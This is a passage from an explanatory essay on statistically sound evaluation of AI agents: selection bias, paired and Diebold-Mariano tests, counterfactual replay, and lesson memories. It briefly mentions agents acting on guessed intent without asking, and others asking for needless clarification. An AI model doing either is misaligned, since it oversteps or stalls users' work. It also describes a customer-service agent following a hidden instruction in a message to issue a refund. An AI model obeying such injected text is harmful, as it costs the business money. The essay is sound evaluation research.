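In the example with two equal candidates, the gap between their errors averages 0.34 degrees, more than the 0.236 in the July storm episode. A gap of that size could therefore easily arise between equally good tools. But the example's standard deviation of 0.3 is invented, so this doesn't show that TimesFM's win was luck.

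The bias is smaller when the candidates' errors rise and fall together. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for the same oil field, which all look too good if the analyst overestimates the amount of oil. A sudden cold front can likewise spoil two forecasts of the same storm. If the errors in the invented example had a correlation of 0.5, the best of two would average 1.58 degrees instead of 1.53.

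The bias also shrinks when one candidate really is much better. If two tools have true average errors of 1.6 and 1.8 degrees, and each error again varies independently by 0.3, the better tool wins 68% of the time and the winner's score is on average 0.15 degrees too good. If the true averages are 0.6 degrees apart, the better tool wins 92% of the time and the bias falls to 0.06 degrees.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the analyst expected beforehand. Suppose the true average errors of the available tools vary around 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a single score has a standard deviation of 0.3. The score then gets a weight of $0.1^2/(0.1^2 + 0.3^2) = 0.1$. If a tool scores 1.35 once, the best estimate of its long-run error is about 1.67. If it averages 1.35 over nine independent episodes, the weight rises to 0.5 and the estimate falls to about 1.53.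 Ben-Haim asks where the prior probabilities would come from. A system with hundreds of stored episodes could use them to estimate how much its tools differ, but a new system would have to guess.

### Choosing the best action in hindsight

An experiment with simulated robots shows how much the same effect can matter when an evaluator uses the outcome to select a candidate. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested Cosmos Policy, a world action model, on simulated kitchen tasks. A world action model controls a robot by generating possible actions and predictions of what will happen next. At each of 263 points in these tasks, the model proposed eight candidate actions. The researchers tried every candidate twice and let the same policy finish the task each time.

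At 215 of the 263 points, all 16 attempts had the same outcome. The candidates moved differently, but the differences didn't decide whether the robot succeeded. Outcomes varied at the other 48 points, but only 20 of these had one candidate that succeeded both times and another that failed both times. Randomly reassigning the results among candidates would produce about 15 such points, so the count of 20 overstates the number of real differences.

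When the researchers chose the best candidate using the same results they scored it on, the success rate was as much as 7.1 points higher than with a random choice. Their main estimate used separate results for choosing and scoring, which leaves less room for the optimizer's curse, and the gain fell to 1.40 points. The 95% interval ran from −0.25 to +3.40, so the experiment doesn't establish any gain. With perfect knowledge of the candidates, the gain would probably lie between the two estimates, because two attempts per candidate are a weak basis for choosing. Choosing by the model's own value estimates did 1.66 points worse than choosing at random.

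The interval also depends on what counts as an independent observation. If each of the 263 points counts separately, it narrows to between +0.31 and +2.60, which excludes zero. But many points came from the same episode of robot activity and shared much of the same situation, so the wider interval, which treats whole episodes as the units, is safer. The same choice would arise in TimeClaw with several forecasts for one station during one heatwave.

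### Pairing the comparisons

Comparing two tools on the same instance removes much of the chance variation that comes from some instances being harder than others. Suppose each tool's error varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 1 degree, mostly because some weeks are harder to predict. Suppose the two tools' errors have a correlation of 0.9, and one tool is truly better by 0.1 degrees on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the evaluator needs about 1,570 weeks per tool if the tools are tested on different weeks, but only about 157 weeks if both are tested on the same ones.

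TimeClaw already pairs its candidates in this way during exploration. Its final test scores have no confidence intervals, and Liu, Li and colleagues could have used pairing there too, by comparing two systems' errors sample by sample.

### How many wins are enough?

Pairing also allows a simple test that counts only wins. If two tools are equally likely to win each comparison, the number of wins follows the same distribution as the number of heads in fair coin tosses. In the earlier example, tool B won 36 of its 60 comparisons with tool A. Equal tools would produce a split at least that uneven about 15.5% of the time, so B's lead could be due to chance. B would have needed 39 wins to pass the usual 5% threshold.

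The result doesn't show that the tools are equal either. If B's true win rate were 60%, 60 comparisons would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time. To detect a true win rate of $p$ with 80% probability, using the 5% threshold, the evaluator needs approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% probability. For a win rate of 60%, the top of the fraction is about 1.39 and the bottom is 0.1, which gives 194 comparisons:

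| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Ties don't count toward these numbers. If half of all episodes tie, as they might on a label task, 194 usable comparisons take about 388 episodes.

TimeClaw has 300 practice instances per task, which is enough to detect a 60% win rate if most of them compare the same two tools. But it revises its rules after every ten notes. Even if all ten compared the same two equally good tools, one or the other would win at least seven times in 34% of such batches. A language model reading those notes could easily mistake seven wins for evidence that one tool is better.

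*Forecast Evaluation and Combination* (Diebold and Lopez, 1995) describes this count of wins, called the sign test, and the related Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of those that favour one tool, so a large win counts for more than a narrow one. It can detect which tool is better with fewer comparisons than the sign test if the differences are spread symmetrically around their middle value. Both tests assume that the comparisons are independent, so 60 wins during one long heatwave would be much weaker evidence than 60 wins in 60 unrelated weeks.

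### Testing the difference in forecast error

Counting wins can hide rare, very large errors, so if the average error matters most, the evaluator should test the size of the errors instead. Diebold and Mariano (1995) introduced the standard test for this in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. The test's null hypothesis is that two forecasts are equally accurate, and the evaluator can choose almost any measure of accuracy, including one that penalises forecasts more for being too low than too high. The forecast errors don't have to be normally distributed or average zero, and they may be correlated over time and between the two forecasts.

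Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, describes the calculation. Let $e_{1t}$ and $e_{2t}$ be the two forecasts' errors at time $t$, and let $L$ turn an error into a loss, such as its absolute size. The test uses the difference in loss at each time and divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$d_t = L(e_{1t}) - L(e_{2t}), \qquad \text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma_{\bar d}}.$$

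If the forecasts are equally accurate and there are enough observations, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The standard error takes some care, because neighbouring differences are often alike. A simple estimate from $T$ differences is

$$\hat\sigma_{\bar d}^{\,2} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{\tau=1}^{m}\hat\gamma_\tau\right),$$

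where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\hat\gamma_\tau$ is the covariance between differences $\tau$ steps apart, and $m$ is the longest gap the evaluator includes.

The July storm episode shows how much the covariance terms can matter. Chronos-2's average loss was 0.236 degrees higher than TimesFM's over 72 hours. Suppose the hourly differences have a standard deviation of 1 degree. If they were independent, the standard error would be 0.118 and DM would be 2.0, just large enough to be significant. If instead each difference has a correlation of 0.7 with the next, 0.49 with the one after that, and so on, the standard error is about 0.28 and DM is about 0.84. Under that assumption, the 72 hours contain about as much information as 13 independent hours.

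Even this calculation may overstate the evidence from a single episode. The test assumes that the average difference and its correlations over time stay the same throughout the record, but forecasts usually get worse toward the end of 72 hours. It makes more sense to subtract one tool's MAE from the other's for each episode, then test those differences across many episodes in date order. If the episodes have different units, the evaluator first has to put the errors on a common scale.

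Diebold stresses that the test compares forecasts, not the models that made them. A significant result would show that TimesFM's forecasts were more accurate over the recorded period. Using that result to choose a tool for next year also requires assuming that the weather, and each tool's behaviour in it, will be similar.

Diebold also describes using regression to check whether the difference in loss depends on some condition, such as the state of the economy. This extension suits TimeClaw's lessons. For the advice to prefer TimesFM near storms, the condition would be whether the week had a storm. If TimesFM's advantage were the same in calm weeks, the advice should drop the mention of storms, but if the advantage appeared only in stormy weeks, a general preference for TimesFM would be a mistake.

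### Confirming a winner on fresh instances

A significant result can still be due to chance when the evaluator makes many comparisons. If TimeClaw's eight forecasting tools were equally good, testing all 28 pairs at the 5% level would produce 1.4 false differences on average. The evaluator can set a stricter threshold for each pair, or use one set of instances to choose a promising tool and another to test it.

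Nguyen followed the second approach in three attempts to improve the small coding agent. Each attempt began with a screen, which ran the unchanged agent and several modified versions twice on the same 48 tasks. The version with the most successes then faced the unchanged agent on tasks that weren't in the screen:

| Attempt | Modified versions | Lead in the screen | Expected lead if all versions were equal | Gain on other tasks |
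|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +6.2 points | +2.4 points | −0.35 points |
| 2 | 2 | +1.0 points | +1.2 points | −0.39 points |
| 3 | 2 | +5.2 points | +1.2 points | +4.10 points |

Nguyen describes the leader of several equal versions as "ahead by construction". The expected leads come from the same calculation as in the forecasting example, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points for each version's score. If nothing had changed, the probability of a lead as large as the observed one would have been 0.09 in the first screen, 0.59 in the second and 0.10 in the third.

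All five modified versions beat the unchanged agent in the first screen, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they shared the same baseline result of 19 successes in 96 runs. The unchanged agent succeeded 21 and 20 times when it repeated the tasks in the later screens, so a slightly unlucky baseline had made every modification look better in the first.

The third attempt shows why repeated runs can't replace new tasks. The modified agent succeeded in 118 of 512 runs and the unchanged agent in 97. That gap is 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from rerunning the two agents, so the modified version is very probably better on those 128 tasks. But much of the gain came from a few software projects, so the evidence that the change would help on other projects was weaker. A test that treated whole projects as the independent units gave a one-sided p-value of 0.04, above Nguyen's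 preset limit of 0.025. This doesn't rule out a real improvement, because Nguyen had estimated that a test of this size would miss a gain of the required size about half the time.

Nguyen also used a simulation to estimate how often a useless change would pass if the rules weren't fixed in advance. After seeing the outcomes, the simulated evaluator removed the tasks on which the change did worst. The change then passed 32% of the time with 72 tasks and 41% with 200. Without the removals, and with similar tasks, it passed less than 2% of the time. Adding tasks made the problem worse because it gave the evaluator more unfavourable results to discard.

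TimeClaw could divide its 300 practice instances similarly, using 100 to find the most promising tool and its strongest rival, and the other 200 to compare them. If the favourite's true win rate against the rival were 60% and few comparisons tied, the second stage would have about an 80% chance of confirming that the favourite is better. The system would have to choose both tools and the test before scoring any of the 200, and no storm should appear in both sets.

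## Does the comparison show why one run won?

Testing on fresh instances can confirm that one approach beats another, but it doesn't show which part of the approach made it better. Two runs usually differ in several ways, including their tools, their steps and the text they relied on, and the score applies to the whole run. TimeClaw still uses a language model to explain the win, and that model's input includes the scores.

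### Two storms, two lessons

Two of TimeClaw's published weather episodes show how uncertain such explanations can be. In the first, the agent had 14 days of hourly temperatures and a report of thunderstorms near the end of that period, and had to predict the temperature trend. One run reasoned from the readings and the storm report and correctly answered "decreasing". The other used the forecasting model Chronos-2 and answered "increasing". According to the recorded insight, the first run won because it put the latest readings and the storm report ahead of a generic forecast.

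The second is the past-trend episode, where the branch that lost was the one that used a tool to line up the storm report with the readings. This time the recommendation was to use daily averages and treat storm text "only as secondary context".

The two lessons don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ. A storm report may help predict tomorrow's temperature, but the label for a past trend depends only on readings the agent already has. TimeClaw also keeps a separate list of rules for each task, so neither lesson would replace the other.

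But neither episode gives much support to the lesson drawn from it. In the past-trend episode, both branches had the storm report and followed the same daily-average rule. The text may have misled the losing branch, or the branch may have made an ordinary mistake. Two runs using the same method would occasionally disagree even on a task this easy.

In the future-trend episode, part of the explanation is wrong. According to the summary, the Chronos-2 branch failed to make the required comparison of daily means, but the trace that Liu and colleagues print shows that it compared a mean of 26.63 degrees for the last observed day with 29.75 for the first forecast day. The difference of 3.12 degrees was well above the 0.5-degree threshold, so "increasing" was the right label for that forecast.

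The forecast itself was the problem. If the reference label follows the same rule, the next day's true mean was below 26.13 degrees, and Chronos-2 was at least 3.6 degrees too warm. In the July storm episode, Chronos-2 also stayed warmer than TimesFM while the air cooled. So the lesson could just as well be to use a different forecasting model after storms, which is unrelated to reading the storm report.

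One of TimeClaw's test examples adds to the doubt. On a shorter version of the future-trend task, the agent ran Chronos-2, compared the same two daily means, found a rise of 4.19 degrees and correctly answered "increasing". This was the procedure that had lost in exploration, with a second forecasting model as an extra check.

The two branches in the future-trend episode differed in both their use of the storm report and their use of a forecasting model. Separating the two would take four kinds of run, and TimeClaw made only two of them:

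| | No forecasting model | Chronos-2 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning uses the storm report | "Decreasing", correct | Not run |
| Reasoning doesn't mention the storm report | Not run | "Increasing", wrong |

If a run with neither the storm report nor the forecast answered "decreasing", the agent didn't need the report to get this label right. If a run with both answered "decreasing", the report may have been enough to correct a warm forecast. Each kind of run would need to be repeated several times, because two runs using the same method would often disagree about a future trend.

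### Change one step and run the rest again

For longer runs, the same idea can be applied as an experiment on a single step. The system returns to the moment before that step, makes a different choice, and lets the agent finish. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a version in which the agent makes the choice again with the same model and instructions. Repeating this many times shows how often the outcome is bad, which can be compared with the original result.

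In Shah's example, a customer-service agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. It goes wrong when it decides to refund the order, although the refund call one step later looks like the mistake.

Even this experiment can mislead, because redoing an early step also lets the agent redo every later step. Suppose a run has three steps and only the second matters. If the agent starts again from the first step, it may choose better at the second, which would make the first seem to have mattered. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new choice still clearly changes the outcome. This rule found the right step in an artificial test with a known answer.

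It works less well when two mistakes cause a failure only in combination. In another of Shah's artificial tests, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent redoes it. If both steps keep their original mistakes, the run always fails. Redoing both lowers the chance of failure to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, a total effect of 91 points. Redoing only one lowers it to 30%, an effect of 70 points. Adding the two single-step effects therefore gives 140 points, well above the total effect of 91.

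The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared result, averages each step's effect over the possible orders of fixing the steps. Fixing either step first removes 70 points of risk, and fixing it second removes the remaining 21, so each step gets (70 + 21)/2 = 45.5 points. Shah's estimates from repeated runs were 44 and 45. These tests show that the calculation works when the causes are known, but they don't show that it finds the causes of real agents' failures.

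A rerun also needs a control, because an agent may succeed on a second try without any useful change. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract the success rate of runs that repeat the original action. If the agent makes $n$ runs with each action, and $s_{\text{new}}$ of them succeed after the replacement and $s_{\text{old}}$ after the original action, the effect of the replacement is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}}{n}.$$

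Canale and Soulis run the agent five times after the replacement and five times after repeating its original action. If the agent succeeded four times after the replacement and once after the original action, the effect would be 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points.

*Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations in a similar way while training agents. The agent identifies a poor step in its run, writes advice for it, and tries again from that step with the advice. One version of the training reinforces an explanation if the new attempt succeeds. It has no control like Canale and Soulis's, so it can reinforce an explanation even when a second attempt without the advice would also have succeeded.

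TimeClaw could easily run such experiments because weather records don't change between attempts, but the experiments would add many runs. Filling in the four cells of the storm table with five runs each takes 20 runs. Doing this for each of 30 rules would take 600 runs, as many as exploring 300 samples with two candidates each. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes an approach that needs fewer runs, in which a model predicts how much every step mattered and reruns of randomly chosen steps are used to correct its predictions.

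### Can a model tell which steps mattered?

If models could reliably identify the important steps by reading a run, the extra runs would be unnecessary. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on 50 runs of household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator by the small model Qwen2.5-7B. At each step, the experiment tried the original action and four alternatives that the model might have chosen, at least three times each. A step's measured effect was the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives. The experiment took 20,538 reruns.

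Zhang compared these effects with three kinds of score that developers use, or could use, to train agents. The first came from a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a judge. The second was based on the probability that the agent's own model assigned to an action once the prompt included the outcome. The third was the agent's confidence in the action at the time. In the first version of the preprint, from August 2026, Zhang concluded that none of the three identified the important steps better than chance.

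The second score is the closest to an explanation written after the result is known. It mostly followed how natural the action looked to the model, with a median rank correlation of 0.75. Including the outcome in the prompt added almost no information about which steps mattered (partial correlation of −0.004). The judge did somewhat better, agreeing with the reruns on whether a step helped or hurt in 84 of 139 cases (60.4%), but the steps it singled out were no more likely than average to have a measured effect.

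The reruns are a less certain standard than those results suggest. Of the 1,768 steps with complete measurements, 30.5% had a nonzero effect, but a single lucky run can make an effect nonzero. A later version of the preprint reports that only 24 steps, or 1.4%, had an effect clearly different from zero. Steps with zero measured effect may still matter. At 1,184 of them, every rerun failed, which rules out only effects larger than about 63 percentage points.

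For the later version, Zhang measured 172 steps again with 16 runs per action, then repeated the measurement independently. Even with 80 runs per step, the two sets of measurements ranked the steps quite differently (rank correlation 0.33), and the second set showed a clear effect at only three steps. Zhang's revised conclusion is more cautious, stating that the judge's scores have a weak positive relationship with the measured effects, but that it remains unclear whether any of the scores can be used to pick out the steps worth changing.

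Zhang also tried to repair 30 failed runs, using one set of reruns to select the best alternative action at a chosen step and a separate set to measure how well it worked. When the chosen step was the one where the agent had been least confident, the new action raised the success rate by 8.5 points over repeating the original action. But the advantage over choosing a step at random was only 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to +13.3. A better action often helped, but it isn't clear that the agent's confidence helped identify which step to change.

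Canale and Soulis's results are more encouraging. They gave 13 recent models 62 failed runs from a simulated shop's back office and told them that each run had failed, but not why. Each model could replace one action in each run. Grok 4.7 did best, improving on a repeat of the original action by 51.3 points, although its lead over the other models could be due to chance. Every model failed to repair the same five runs.

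These models are much stronger than the ones Zhang tested, and their task was easier in one respect because they could choose any step where a correction would work, even if a different step caused the failure. For example, if an agent reads an outdated refund policy early on and issues the wrong refund much later, opening the current policy at any point in between might prevent the wrong refund. The result therefore shows that strong models can often identify a correction that would have helped, which is useful for writing lessons, but it doesn't show that they can identify what went wrong first.

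The choice of step still matters. When Canale and Soulis made a strong model replace the last action, its result fell by 17.1 points. They also cite earlier work showing that always blaming the last step would match the official answer in 67–96% of cases on several benchmarks, so a model could do well on them without understanding the failures.

### What cleaning and storage can catch

TimeClaw applies several protections before an episode's summary can influence a later prompt. The first is a cleaning step that removes answers, wording about the agent software, and details that wouldn't apply to other tasks. This keeps the 72 recorded temperatures out of a rule, but the rule can still contain a wrong reason. The false claim that the Chronos-2 branch missed the daily-mean comparison could pass this step because it contains no answer or software wording and sounds like general advice.

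Each stored rule has a confidence value, a record of evidence, a reason and the conditions in which it applies. When new evidence arrives, the system can strengthen the rule, merge it with a similar one or record a conflict with a competing rule. A flag marks rules that are still too unstable to use in prompts.

More evidence may not correct a rule that gives the wrong reason for a win, though it can correct one based on a lucky win. Suppose the branch that reads the storm report never runs a forecasting model, and the other branch always runs Chronos-2. If the first branch wins 50 more episodes, the rule's confidence should rise, but we still won't know whether it won by reading the report or by skipping the forecast. A conflict would appear only if the first branch started losing. The system needs episodes that vary one of these choices and keep the other fixed.

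Liu and colleagues don't test any of these protections, since none of their ablations removes the cleaning step, the confidence values, the conflict records or the flag on its own. They attribute TimeClaw's gains to better procedures and cite the ablations and published traces as evidence. The ablations suggest that the stored experience helps, but the traces can't show which parts of it help.

*ContraMem* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter protections for an agent that operates simulated apps. The recorded runs must support every part of a lesson. If every run of a task failed, the system may store a diagnosis or a way to recover, but not a supposed method for completing the task. A second model, the curator, then decides whether to add the lesson, merge it with an existing one, narrow its conditions or ignore it. The curator can't introduce a rule of its own.

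Deng and colleagues test the curator directly. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 104 of 160 new tasks when the system stored every proposed lesson, and 115 when the curator managed the collection. The number of lessons about tasks also fell from 273 to 205. The 11 extra successes could partly be luck, but TimeClaw's protections lack this kind of test.

### Useful lessons without proven reasons

Despite these doubts, a lesson can help even if its stated reason is wrong. An agent told to rely on storm reports may do better only because it stops trusting Chronos-2 forecasts that are too warm. An evaluator can test whether the advice works by giving it to the agent on new tasks, without knowing why it works.

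Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, give some support to comparing runs for this purpose. Their agent works through a sequence of web tasks and stores lessons for later ones. When it makes several runs of the same task, a language model looks for patterns that hold across them and discards those that seem accidental. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash had these success rates:

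| How the system learned | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One run per task | 49.7% |
| Five runs per task, with separate lessons from each | 52.4% |
| Five runs per task, compared before writing lessons | 55.1% |

With the number of runs held fixed, comparing them added 2.7 points, which would be five tasks if the set had 187. Both five-run results also benefit from choosing among five attempts at each task. When one attempt was picked at random for scoring, the agent with lessons from comparison reached 53.0%, so those lessons still seem to help when the agent gets only one try.

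ReasoningBank has no reference answers during learning. A model judges whether each run succeeded, and on the shopping tasks it was right only 72.7% of the time. In simulations, results were similar with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, and best with perfect labels. Many of its lessons must have explained a success or failure that didn't happen, which fits the idea that lessons can help even when their explanations are unreliable. In the Youtu-Agent Team's maths tests, by contrast, groups of runs without reference answers produced only small gains.

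ContraMem provides stronger evidence because its test tasks are separate from the ones it learned from. Three models each attempted 200 practice tasks once, and the system compared their runs on each task. One of the resulting lessons came from a task with an unclear request. The failing agents guessed what the user wanted and acted on it, while the successful agent finished the safe part of the work and asked a question. Deng and colleagues then tested each model on 200 new tasks:

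| Lessons in the prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 28.0% | 23.0% | 26.2% |
| From the model's own runs | 50.5% | 51.0% | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| From all three models' runs | 61.0% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 55.3% |

The shared lessons also raised the success rate of Qwen3.7 Plus, which had contributed no runs, from 18.5% to 35.5%. Across all four models, the lessons turned 232 failures into successes and 23 successes into failures, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the new failures came from overly broad advice, which led models, for example, to ask for clarification when the request was already clear.

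Comparison accounts for only part of the 29-point gain in success rate. A model learning from its own runs gained 21 points, even though it had one run per task and nothing to compare it with. For Claude, the shared lessons added only 1.5 points to the gain from learning from its own runs.

Deng and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 three runs per practice task, the same number as in the shared version. On 120 new tasks, success was 68.3% with lessons from one GPT-5.5 run per practice task, 70.0% with three GPT-5.5 runs, and 77.5% with one run from each of the three models. The two extra GPT-5.5 runs led to about two more solved tasks, and replacing them with runs from the other models led to nine more than that. The additional gain may come from more informative contrasts between runs or from the other two models' knowledge. TimeClaw's branches all use the same language model, but their different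 tools may provide some of the variety that different models would.

How a system stores and retrieves lessons may matter more than comparison. Deng and colleagues also tested ACE, an earlier method that reads one run at a time and puts its whole collection of advice in the prompt. With access to all three models' runs, ACE reached 44.2% on the same 120 tasks, while ContraMem reached 68.3% with GPT-5.5's single runs. ContraMem retrieves only a few relevant lessons and keeps advice about individual app functions separate from advice about whole tasks.

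These tests show that a collection of lessons helps on average, but individual lessons in it may not. A wrong reason can also become harmful when circumstances change. If a better forecasting model replaced Chronos-2, an agent that had learned to put storm reports ahead of forecasts might ignore a good forecast. Earlier tests wouldn't reveal this, so the system should retest its lessons whenever its models or tools change.
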